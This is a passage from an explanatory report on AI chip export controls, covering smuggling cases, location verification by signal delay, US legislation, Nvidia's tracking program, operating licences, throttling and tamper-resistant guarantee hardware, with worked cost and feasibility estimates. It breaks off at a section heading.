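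Some alleged smuggling schemes are very large. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October US authorities arrested a man accused of sending China servers worth over $300 million with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. In November the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, and six other companies in the region, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

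Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. In a statement to Tom's Hardware for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and put the diversion found in recent court cases at less than half of one percent. Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia's figure covers only diversion that came out in court and appears to be a share of all controlled US products, whereas Epoch's is a share of China's AI computing power. Smuggled chips could therefore be a very small share of Nvidia's sales and still matter a lot to China.

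Even when someone finds a suspicious chip online, its location can be hard to establish. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at internet addresses registered in China, because their operators had left a monitoring tool open to the public. But The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) notes Lava's caution that a chip's traffic can pass through China while the chip is elsewhere.

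### Measuring distance by delay

Satellite positioning is no better against a determined owner. Its signals often don't reach inside a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by Brass and Aarne, therefore recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message, which is much less precise but harder to fool.

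A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature. When the signature arrives, the landmark stops the clock and checks it. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner can't prepare the reply in advance.

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, and it has to cover the distance twice. If the round trip takes *t* seconds, the distance *d* between the chip and the landmark therefore satisfies

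d ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2

in kilometres, which is 100 km for every millisecond. A chip that answers in 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. A chip 3,800 km away can't answer over fibre in less than 38 milliseconds. The owner can hold back a reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make a signal arrive sooner than its speed allows.

The chip's reply to each landmark gives a circle on a map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Export enforcement needs less precision, because one circle that contains no part of China is enough to show that the chip is not there.

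Brass and Aarne work through an example with a landmark in Osaka and real network timings. A message from a data centre in Tokyo takes 4.665 milliseconds each way, so a chip there must be within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. If the Japanese buyer had secretly resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the message would take 24.24 milliseconds each way. The chip could then be anywhere within 4,848 km of Osaka, an area that includes much of China. A chip in Tokyo with a bad connection could produce the same result, so it wouldn't prove the chip was in China, but it would give the regulator a reason to ask the buyer where the chip was.

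| Method | Usual accuracy | How an owner might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 metres | Fake the satellite signal |
| Phone masts, wifi and internet addresses | 50 to 500 metres in cities, for masts and wifi | Send traffic through another place, or imitate the radio signals |
| Signal delay | 10 to 1,000 km | Copy the chip's key, or take over a landmark |
| Site inspection | The building | Rearrange the equipment before an expected visit |

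### Why the key has to be in the chip

Measuring response times needs no special hardware, since the landmark can be an off-the-shelf server and ordinary software can handle the messages. But any computer can answer a message quickly, so a fast answer doesn't show where a particular chip is unless only that chip could have signed it.

Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, and leaves a small computer behind to respond in its place. If the computer doesn't have the chip's signing key, it has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signed reply. Forwarding adds at least 25 milliseconds, so the response time measured by a landmark in Kuala Lumpur no longer rules out China. If the smuggler has copied the key onto the computer, it can reply within a millisecond or so. The landmark's measurement is then accurate for the computer but is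 mistaken for the chip's location.

Location verification is one of the clearest cases for hardware anchoring. If the key were in a file on the server's disk, the owner could copy it in seconds, and better landmarks or timing software would not help. With the key fixed in the chip, the owner would have to attack the hardware instead.

Verifying location does not necessarily require a new chip design. Nvidia already puts signing keys in its data-centre chips for confidential computing. James Petrie, a computing security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the chips already have the necessary key. Researchers have also demonstrated the method on H100 chips using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia would need only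 a firmware update, since the chips already have the hardware to communicate.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an attacker with physical access to the chip could potentially extract the key. They propose recognising each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy in small tests, but it would have to tell apart hundreds of thousands of chips to be useful for export controls.

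### Slow networks, borders and silence

Signals on the public internet rarely take the direct route. According to IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai takes about 356 milliseconds, roughly the same as between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far. By the formula above, 356 milliseconds puts the chip within 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so that measurement doesn't rule out any location.

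Landmarks therefore have to be close to the permitted data centres and well connected to them. This is easier in some countries than in others. Kuala Lumpur and Singapore are both more than 1,500 km from the nearest large part of China, so a chip in either city has about 15 milliseconds to answer a local landmark, which should be plenty. Gdansk, in Poland, is only about 100 km from Kaliningrad, which is part of Russia and so also under export restrictions. A landmark in Gdansk could rule out Kaliningrad only if the reply came within about one millisecond, and a chip that really was in Gdansk might miss that limit if its connection was indirect.

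A regulator could get smaller circles by assuming that signals travel at typical internet speeds instead of the maximum speed in fibre. But a smuggler could then rent a private fibre line that avoids the usual congestion and makes the chip seem closer than it is. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. That is expensive for a few chips but probably affordable for the owner of a large cluster.

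Using the maximum speed in fibre removes that weakness, but radio and laser links can be faster. To allow for them, the regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. Each millisecond of round-trip time would then allow 150 km instead of 100, which would cause more false alarms. After experiments with real network timings, Brass and Aarne suspect that more than half of the checks on chips close to a landmark might fail to clear them.

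The landmarks need protection too, because an intruder who controls one can make it report false times. In one study that Brass and Aarne cite, an attacker who controlled a third of the landmarks moved a device's apparent position by about 700 km. Landmarks inside China would be especially vulnerable to attack, although a scheme that only checks whether chips are outside China does not need them.

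Most smuggled chips would probably send no reply rather than a misleading one, since a buyer in China has no reason to connect them to an American server. But an honest owner's chip may also fail to reply, for example because it is in storage or in a secure data centre with no internet connection. A missing reply is informative only if someone knows which chips should be answering and from where. Like Shavit's inspection scheme, the method therefore needs a register of chips, and keeping it accurate when chips change hands is largely a matter of record-keeping and law.

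Even then, the chips may stop responding too late for officials to recover them. If the buyer was a shell company, it may have closed by the time officials visit. They would still find out which distributor supplied it and could stop the next shipment, which is much better than hearing about the loss in a court case two years later.

### The cost of checking

Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, with most of the effort in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and eastern Europe. They put the cost of each server at $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Forty servers at the top of those ranges would cost, over three years,

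40 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $900,000

which fits their overall estimate of less than $1 million for several years.

That estimate now looks low. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is that 100 to 500 servers would be needed at about $25,000 each per year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Using existing cloud servers might reduce the cost. Both estimates are small compared with the $300 million of servers in the October arrest, but neither seems to include salaries for people to follow up suspicious results.

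The most thorough comparison of methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published in September 2026. It judged each method by whether officials could verify the result, how accurate and secure it was, and how easily they could repeat it. It favoured delay measurements, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, over inventory software and inspections by post or video. It also found that measuring delays was more cost-effective than inspecting sites, and that this advantage would grow with the number of chips.

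CSET's support is qualified, however. It expects the system to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, and calls the price "feasible but non-trivial", but says the shortcomings have received too little attention. One is precision, which CSET puts at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). CSET also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, and a certified third party to run the landmarks. Otherwise a chip company could be checking whether its own customers had broken the rules, and it would have a commercial reason not to check thoroughly.

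### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a companion bill in the House. The original version would have given the government 180 days to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips before export. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*.

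In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups asked Congress to study the technical feasibility first. Some critics argued that 180 days was unrealistic because major chip redesigns usually take two to three years. That objection is weak if the keys are already in the chips and firmware can do the rest. According to one IAPS estimate, the work could take as little as six months.

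The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised bill in March 2026. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year and lets it choose among several kinds of mechanism, including delay measurement and periodic audits. Rehman, who stresses having no legal training, points out that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced, so an owner who expects the auditors can move incriminating equipment first. Audits are still useful because they can cover data centres that are deliberately cut off from the internet.

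That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

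The association has a stronger case for calling the technology "untested" than for calling it "infeasible." A demonstration with willing participants can show that the timing works, but not how the system would cope with thousands of smugglers trying to defeat it. As for feasibility, the committee's version of the bill requires only techniques that are feasible when it becomes law, so it doesn't oblige companies to do the impossible. The greater risk may be that the Commerce Department accepts a method that is too easy. Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, and CSET considers inventory tools less robust than delay measurements.

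On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which removed the last obstacle in the negotiations. Negotiators had not released the final text, and the bill was not yet law. Sources told Eastland that the bill had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the bill has a good chance of becoming law.

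The Act would not necessarily stop a chip from working if it turned up in China. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version that says the Act doesn't require mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing". If the final text keeps that clause, a chip could keep running at full speed even after officials learned that it was probably in Shenzhen.

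In 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, argued that location checks make sense only if the US government cares about limiting China's access to chips. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, about a sixth of that number. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. But legal sales on that scale would have made smuggling a minor part of the problem.

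### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia has meanwhile started to build its own system, Fleet Intelligence. It was optional until 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use it. The announcement came three days before the company's chief executive testified in the Senate. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

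Fleet Intelligence is a free program that the customer installs on its servers. It sends data about the chips to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the system also uses communication delays to assess whether the chips are where they should be. Cryptographic attestation confirms that Blackwell and Rubin chips are genuine. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) mentions no attestation for the older Hopper chips. If Hopper chips do report without it, their owners could falsify the data much more easily.

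The rule does little about a shell company that never intended to run a data centre, because the company can choose not to install the program. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't announced any penalties for that. Nvidia also hasn't given a start date or explained exactly how it will establish locations during audits.

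Coverage is still small. Nvidia says the program runs on more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Its spokesman told Tom's Hardware in October that "tens of millions" of its graphics chips were in service in approved countries. That would put coverage at around 1% or less, although the larger figure may include chips outside data centres. Smugglers can still choose from many chips that nobody is checking.

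### Chips rented from abroad

A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet instead of smuggling it, and the chip will pass every location check because it hasn't moved. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats a chip's location, the identity of its user and the purpose of its work as three things to verify separately. Delay measurements address only location, so they would not distinguish a hospital's chatbot from a prohibited training run in the next rack.

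In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips through overseas data centres. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence package, would restrict such access by law. Nvidia says it will apply the Commerce Department's rule worldwide. Enforcing the rule depends mainly on cloud companies knowing who their customers are, including those who rent through an intermediary. A signed reply from the chip doesn't contain that information.

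## Operating licences, compute meters and off-switches

A location check does not stop a smuggled chip from running, but an operating licence would. The licence is a signed file, held on the chip, that allows it to do a certain amount of work. Once the chip has done that work, it stops or slows down until it receives another file. A smuggled chip would stop when its last licence ran out, even if nobody had found it.

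*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* divides an operating-licence system into three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks the chip's use, and a throttling action that takes effect when the chip's allowance runs out. Proposals for these systems differ in what the meter counts, how severely they throttle the chip, and how deep in the chip the parts are built.

### Licences delivered as firmware

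The least ambitious design needs no new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a minimal version of offline licensing. The chip does not need an internet connection, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

Each licence is a small file that contains the chip's identity number, the licence's own serial number, and the number of clock cycles it allows. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that ticks 1.7 billion times a second would use that up in

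10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 590,000 seconds

or just under a week.

When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the number of cycles granted is sensible, and that the regulator's signature is valid. If so, it records the serial number, adds the cycles to its allowance and starts work. The allowance falls with every cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence, and if it finds none, it does no more computing.

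The design depends on three hardware features. The chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, or the owner could load a version without the licence check. It must also reject signed firmware from before the check existed. A counter that can only go up sets the oldest version the chip accepts. Finally, the chip needs some memory that the owner can't rewrite, or the owner could restore an earlier record and use the same licence forever.

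Nvidia's product documentation implies that the H100 has all three. Petrie therefore estimates that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the scheme could reach both new and existing chips within a year. The estimate is rough because the chip details needed to confirm it are not public.

The protected memory may run out of room to record used licences. A chip can record each one by burning a fuse, which nobody can restore, but Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days on average. Switching the chip off forfeits the rest of the current licence, so every restart also uses up a fuse. The chip could instead send out a random number each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. It would then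 need no record of old licences, but it couldn't start without the regulator.

The claim about existing chips also depends on their owners installing the update, though they gain nothing from it. Petrie suggests requiring them to install it by law, or making future purchases or the warranty conditional on it. Like Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement, these measures would have little effect on someone who bought smuggled chips. Firmware licensing would be much stronger on chips that leave the factory with it installed and the counter already set to reject older firmware.

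### What a meter can show

Petrie chose clock cycles because they are easy to count and the aim was only to turn chips on or off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing a FLOP budget for each chip so that training above a certain scale would need outside approval. It describes the result as a "controllable pause button" for governments or international bodies. But a regulator needs more than a count from each chip to single out large training runs.

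Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the level above which a 2023 US executive order required reports, and spreads the work over 100,000 chips. Each chip's counter records

10²⁶ ÷ 10⁵ = 10²¹ FLOP

At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a realistic pace for an H100, that takes

10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 29 days. A chip that spent the same 29 days answering chatbot questions at that pace would show the same count. A limit low enough to interrupt the training run would also interrupt every other busy chip, and a limit high enough to spare them would let the run finish.

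Adding up each owner's counters doesn't solve this, because a cloud company with 100,000 busy chips would pass 10²⁶ FLOP every month even if none of its customers trained a large model. The regulator has to know which chips worked together on one job.

Meters could track other quantities too. The table draws on a list in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* and gives examples of ordinary work that would raise the same count.

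| What the meter counts | What a high count suggests | Ordinary work with a high count |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles or energy | The chip has been busy | Almost any steady job |
| Arithmetic operations | Large matrix multiplications | Running a chatbot |
| Transfers to and from memory | Moving weights and training data | Running a chatbot |
| Traffic between chips | Training on many chips | Running a model too big for one chip |
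| Traffic with the host processor | Loading training data, saving snapshots | Loading any large dataset |

Several counters together would be harder to fool than one. Someone could avoid a floating-point meter by training with whole numbers, but the reading on an energy meter would still rise. The H100 already has counters for most of these quantities. But engineers intended them for finding faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter against a hostile owner.

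None of these counts identifies the other chips on the job. To link the counts, each chip would have to record which chips it exchanged data with and sign that list along with its count. The regulator could then combine the lists into a map of each group and add up the group's total. No single component has that map today, because a host processor has information only about its own server's connections, and a network switch only about the devices plugged into it. Encrypted links would help, because chips could be required to prove their identities to each other before agreeing on a key. Blackwell chips already encrypt their links within a server, so part of the hardware exists.

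Even a complete map would show only that chips worked together, which doesn't prove they were training a model, because large chatbots also run on several chips at once. But running one copy of a model usually takes far fewer chips than training a leading one, so a regulator who knew the size of each group of chips could ignore nearly all the groups.

### Slower chips and fixed groups

In January 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a way to avoid the linking problem. A government could limit in advance how many chips can work together, instead of working out afterwards which ones did.

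They also proposed a licensing scheme that cuts a chip to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Ansari reports that they compared this to Intel On Demand, a commercial scheme in which customers buy licences to unlock features of an Intel processor. Intel's scheme shows that chip makers can sell a product that enforces a licence. But Intel customers who don't pay only miss out on extra features, whereas owners of these chips would lose nearly all the performance they had bought, so they would have far more reason to attack the mechanism.

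If throttled to 1% of their performance, 10,000 smuggled chips would do the work of 100. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) describes a gentler method that restricts the chip's memory system by degrees. One version shrinks the cache, a small, fast store for data the chip will soon reuse. In a simulation of Nvidia's A100, cutting a memory resource like this to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80%. The change took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second, and the method needed very little extra circuitry. Shrinking the cache slowed prompt processing but hardly affected answer generation, while adding delay to the cache did the reverse.

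An 80% cut leaves the chip with a fifth of its speed, so an owner could make up the loss by using five times as many chips. Such a cut seems better suited to slowing a suspicious job while someone investigates it than to making smuggled chips useless. Ma and Forzani also rely on other systems to decide when to slow the chip.

RAND's proposal for limiting cooperation is the Fixed Set. Each chip belongs to a pre-approved group, or pod, and can exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in it. At the pace in the earlier example, a pod of 256 chips would need

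10²⁶ ÷ (256 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 9.8 × 10⁸ seconds

or 31 years, to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run. Even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would take it about three years. The regulator wouldn't have to count anything.

This works only if the links between pods are slow enough. Ansari mentions a proposal, from a US government request for comment, to allow less than 1 gigabyte a second outside the pod. Pods that train a model together have to exchange their changes to its weights regularly. For a model with 405 billion parameters, one exchange is about 810 gigabytes, the same size as its weights. If the whole pod shares a link of 1 gigabyte a second, each exchange takes at least 13 minutes. If each of the 256 chips has its own link of that speed and they divide the data among them, it takes about three seconds. The limit would therefore have to apply to the pod as a whole. Training methods that can use ordinary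 internet links would weaken even a pod-wide limit. Ansari rates chip-level limits as speculative and notes that nobody has published a limit that would block the largest training runs while sparing other large-scale computing.

Maintenance is also difficult, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would not be on the pod's approved list. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists secure replacement as an open question. It also describes an adjustable cap, under which each chip checks the identities of the others and connects to no more than a set number of them. A regulator could raise or lower that number remotely. This would make repairs easier, but it would also give attackers a new target, the command that raises the cap.

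With either version, a few compromised chips could carry data between many pods. The owner could also send data through the host processors, which is slower but needs no tampering. By contrast, someone trying to get around operating licences would have to defeat the mechanism on every chip they wanted to use.

The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets of chips (pods), bandwidth limits and offline licensing among the mechanisms that could enforce conditions on exported chips. Combining them makes sense because a licence can disable a stolen chip, while a pod can limit what a chip's legal owner does with it.

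### Thousands of switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across the chip instead of using a single licence check in firmware. Each block requires its own licence and controls an essential part of the chip's work, such as part of an addition or a junction that steers data left or right. When a block's licensed allowance runs out, the part it controls stops working and the chip produces wrong results.

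To renew its allowance, a block generates a random 128-bit number. The chip's owner passes the number to the licensing authority, which signs it and sends back the signature. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuit and increases its allowance. The allowance falls as the chip works and resets to zero whenever the chip is powered on. Each block is therefore a dead man's switch, which stops the chip unless permission keeps arriving. An owner could easily defeat a switch that waited for an "off" signal by keeping the chip in a shielded room with no network. In the main design the block holds only a public key, so an attacker who reads its contents learns nothing useful.

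The paper claims that the blocks would take up very little of the chip. Checking a signature takes about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and the paper rounds this up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks the total is

10,000 × 40,000 = 4 × 10⁸ transistors

and an H100 has 80 billion, so the share is

4 × 10⁸ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 0.5%

The arithmetic is right for the number of transistors, but the share of the chip's area could be somewhat larger, because designers pack transistors more tightly in memory than in logic. Fitting the blocks among circuits whose signals must arrive on time is probably a bigger problem than finding space for them, and the paper concedes that this could complicate the physical design.

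Renewals would also involve more traffic than the paper suggests. It estimates that a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. But 10,000 numbers of 16 bytes each come to 160 kilobytes, so the estimate better fits a chip with several hundred blocks. Either amount is small, but a data centre that stays off the internet to protect its secrets may object to sending out any file that it can't read. The authority would have a lot to sign as well. If 100,000 chips had 10,000 blocks each and renewed twice a day, it would have to produce

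100,000 × 10,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

unless one signature could cover many blocks.

The paper recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip, some using different cryptography and some using none, so that one mathematical breakthrough wouldn't unlock everything. Its main threat model is a secret project with about $1 billion that aims to unlock 10,000 chips or more. How well the blocks would resist physical removal is a separate question.

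### Firmware or silicon

| | Licence check in firmware | Security blocks in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Time until first use | Within a year, by Petrie's estimate | Two to four years |
| Chips already sold | Covered if the owner installs the update | Not covered |
| Correcting a mistake | Release new firmware | Make a new chip |
| Removal by software | Possible through a flaw in any signed version the chip still accepts | Very hard if the circuit has no design flaw |
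| Removal by physical attack | One mechanism per chip | Thousands per chip |

Firmware is easier to repair, but only with the owner's cooperation. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer signed a version with a security hole, owners could exploit it indefinitely on chips that had not moved past that version. An owner who wanted to escape the licences would have no reason to install the correction. If the blocks are built into the circuit, no flawed version can be released later, but honest users locked out by a design error may have to wait for new chips.

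Rapid growth in AI computing power makes the longer wait for new silicon less of a problem. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years after the new design went on sale, the total would be about 28 times larger (2^4.8), and older chips would provide roughly 4% of it. Most of those older chips would still exist, though, and together they might be enough for a very large training run.

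Petrie proposes implementing licensing first in firmware and later in hardware, with the same licence format for both. That seems the right order if a government wants licensing at all, because regulators would discover the mistakes in their renewal process while engineers could still change the chip's design.

### When a renewal fails

A licensed chip stops working if it does not receive permission to run, whatever the reason. The owner may be a smuggler, the authority's servers may be down, or a clerk may have typed the wrong identity number.

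A hospital might use an AI model on its own eight-chip server to help read scans. If the server's last licence ran out in the middle of the day, Petrie's design would stop the server, while RAND's would slow it to 1% of its normal speed. A scan that normally took three seconds would then take five minutes, which might be tolerable for one emergency but not for a full day's patients.

A research cluster has a different problem, because the chips in a training run usually work in step and all of them wait if one stops. Suppose each chip renews daily and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to do so. With 1,000 chips, the chance of at least one failure on a given day is

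P = 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^1,000 ≈ 1%

With 100,000 chips it is 63%. Large clusters already lose chips to ordinary faults and restart from a saved snapshot, so isolated failures would mostly be a nuisance. But if the licensing service itself failed, every chip's licence could run out at about the same time, and spare chips wouldn't help.

Security blocks would have to be extremely reliable. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would have a billion blocks, any of which could spoil its chip's results. If each block needed two renewals a day, the cluster would average less than one false stop a day only if fewer than one in two billion renewals failed. Repeating the request would fix a lost message, so this standard applies mainly to faults in the blocks. Having so many blocks makes the switch hard to remove, but it also gives an honest user's chip more ways to stop. *Embedded Off-Switches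 for AI Compute* acknowledges this risk and predicts that the methods chip designers use for other components will control it.

To handle network failures, the paper recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup. It also recommends keeping several copies of the signing keys in different places, because losing all of them would permanently disable every chip. Petrie's firmware design would let a chip store several licences in advance. These measures give honest owners time to fix a problem, but they also let dishonest owners keep using their chips for just as long after the authority cuts them off. An owner with ten stored weekly licences could ignore a shutdown order for ten weeks.

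Longer licences would not protect the hospital from a power cut. The blocks start from zero whenever the power returns, so a storm that cut both the electricity and the network would leave the chips locked even after the hospital's generator started. Chips with stored firmware licences could restart without outside help. A block that numbered its licences instead of drawing random numbers could presumably accept spare licences too.

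A regulator could also treat small owners more leniently. Eight chips, each running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, perform about 10²³ FLOP in a year, a hundredth of the EU's threshold. There would therefore be little risk of the hospital training a leading model on a year-long licence. The main risk would be a thief gathering many such servers, which a Fixed Set could make harder to combine.

### Prototypes and Foster's bill

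Intel's and Nvidia's products already contain parts of these systems, but the complete systems are much less advanced. Petrie's papers describe designs, and Ma and Forzani tested their brake in a simulator. Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and colleagues that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" because they lack functional prototypes. Ansari also rates embedded off-switches as still needing research and development.

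Petrie estimates that a firmware prototype would take only three months. But outside researchers can't test one on an H100, because the chip rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, a restriction that would also stop owners from removing the licence check. A convincing test therefore probably needs Nvidia's cooperation, or a law that requires it.

Bill Foster, the congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a law in 2027 that would go well beyond it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays an interview with MIT Technology Review, his bill would require licences for operating advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

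The outline does not specify how long a licence would last or whether a firmware check would be enough. If the bill gave companies a year to comply, as the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act does, firmware would be the only realistic option. If it required security blocks in the circuit, the first compliant chips would probably appear between 2029 and 2031, and every chip sold before then would lack those blocks.

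## Programmable guarantee processors and checks between rival states

An operating licence lets a government decide whether a chip runs, but a treaty might need to limit what the chip runs, and its members may want to change those limits later. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed device that would check and enforce whatever rules its controllers load onto it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using it as a neutral referee, because major powers are unlikely to find an institution they would all trust with their AI secrets.

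### Inside the sealed case

In this design, each AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed case with a second, much smaller chip, the guarantee processor, which enforces the rules. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip. It could then repeat random pieces of the AI chip's arithmetic and compare the answers. Because the guarantee processor doesn't have to be fast, its makers could publish its whole design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. Outsiders could scan random samples of the processor to see whether they match the published design.

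If the guarantee processor relied on the AI chip's own reports, anyone who altered the AI chip's firmware could fool it. The design therefore includes an interlock, a component that all data and instructions must pass through on their way in or out. The interlock can read traffic, block it, or encrypt it so that only approved devices can use it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so encrypting all that traffic would take

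900 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.4%

as much computing as the chip itself can do. Encrypting only the traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5%.

For outside engineers, the most promising place for an interlock is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Another company can make the card, so Nvidia wouldn't have to redesign its chips. However, the big cloud companies have their own network hardware, which would be costly to replace. The card also doesn't carry the fast traffic between chips in the same server, so the sealed case would probably have to enclose the whole server.

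A mesh of fine wires in the walls of the case would detect drilling, because a broken wire changes the mesh's electrical properties. A battery would keep the sensors working if someone unplugged the machine. Companies already sell small security processors in such cases, though when Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products held the top rating under the US government's standard. AI chips are harder to enclose. They can give off 1,200 watts of heat, so the case needs air or liquid cooling that leaves no opening for a probe. They also fail fairly often, and technicians couldn't open the case to replace one. A larger case could contain spare chips, but an attacker who opened it would get all of them.

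If the sensors detect an intrusion, the device erases its secret keys. It can also destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge of voltage or a thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. A tamper-evident case may be enough to show that a past training run was legal, but to guarantee that a chip will never break a rule, the device must destroy the chip before the owner can get around the rule. A false alarm would then ruin an expensive chip, so the sensors have to be very reliable. Petrie and colleagues keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

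New rules arrive as firmware, which the guarantee processor accepts only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it. If five states hold keys and the device requires four signatures, no state can change the rules or block a change alone, but any two can block one. An owner could avoid a new rule by not installing it, so the guarantee processor would also stop the AI chip after too long without an update, perhaps three months. Dalrymple, speaking under his nickname, Davidad, in *flexHEG*, suggested much more frequent updates, perhaps one every ten minutes, so that governments could respond to an AI emergency. The updates could arrive over a one-way link, which would let a data centre receive them without sending anything out.

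### A training cap, from signature to shutdown

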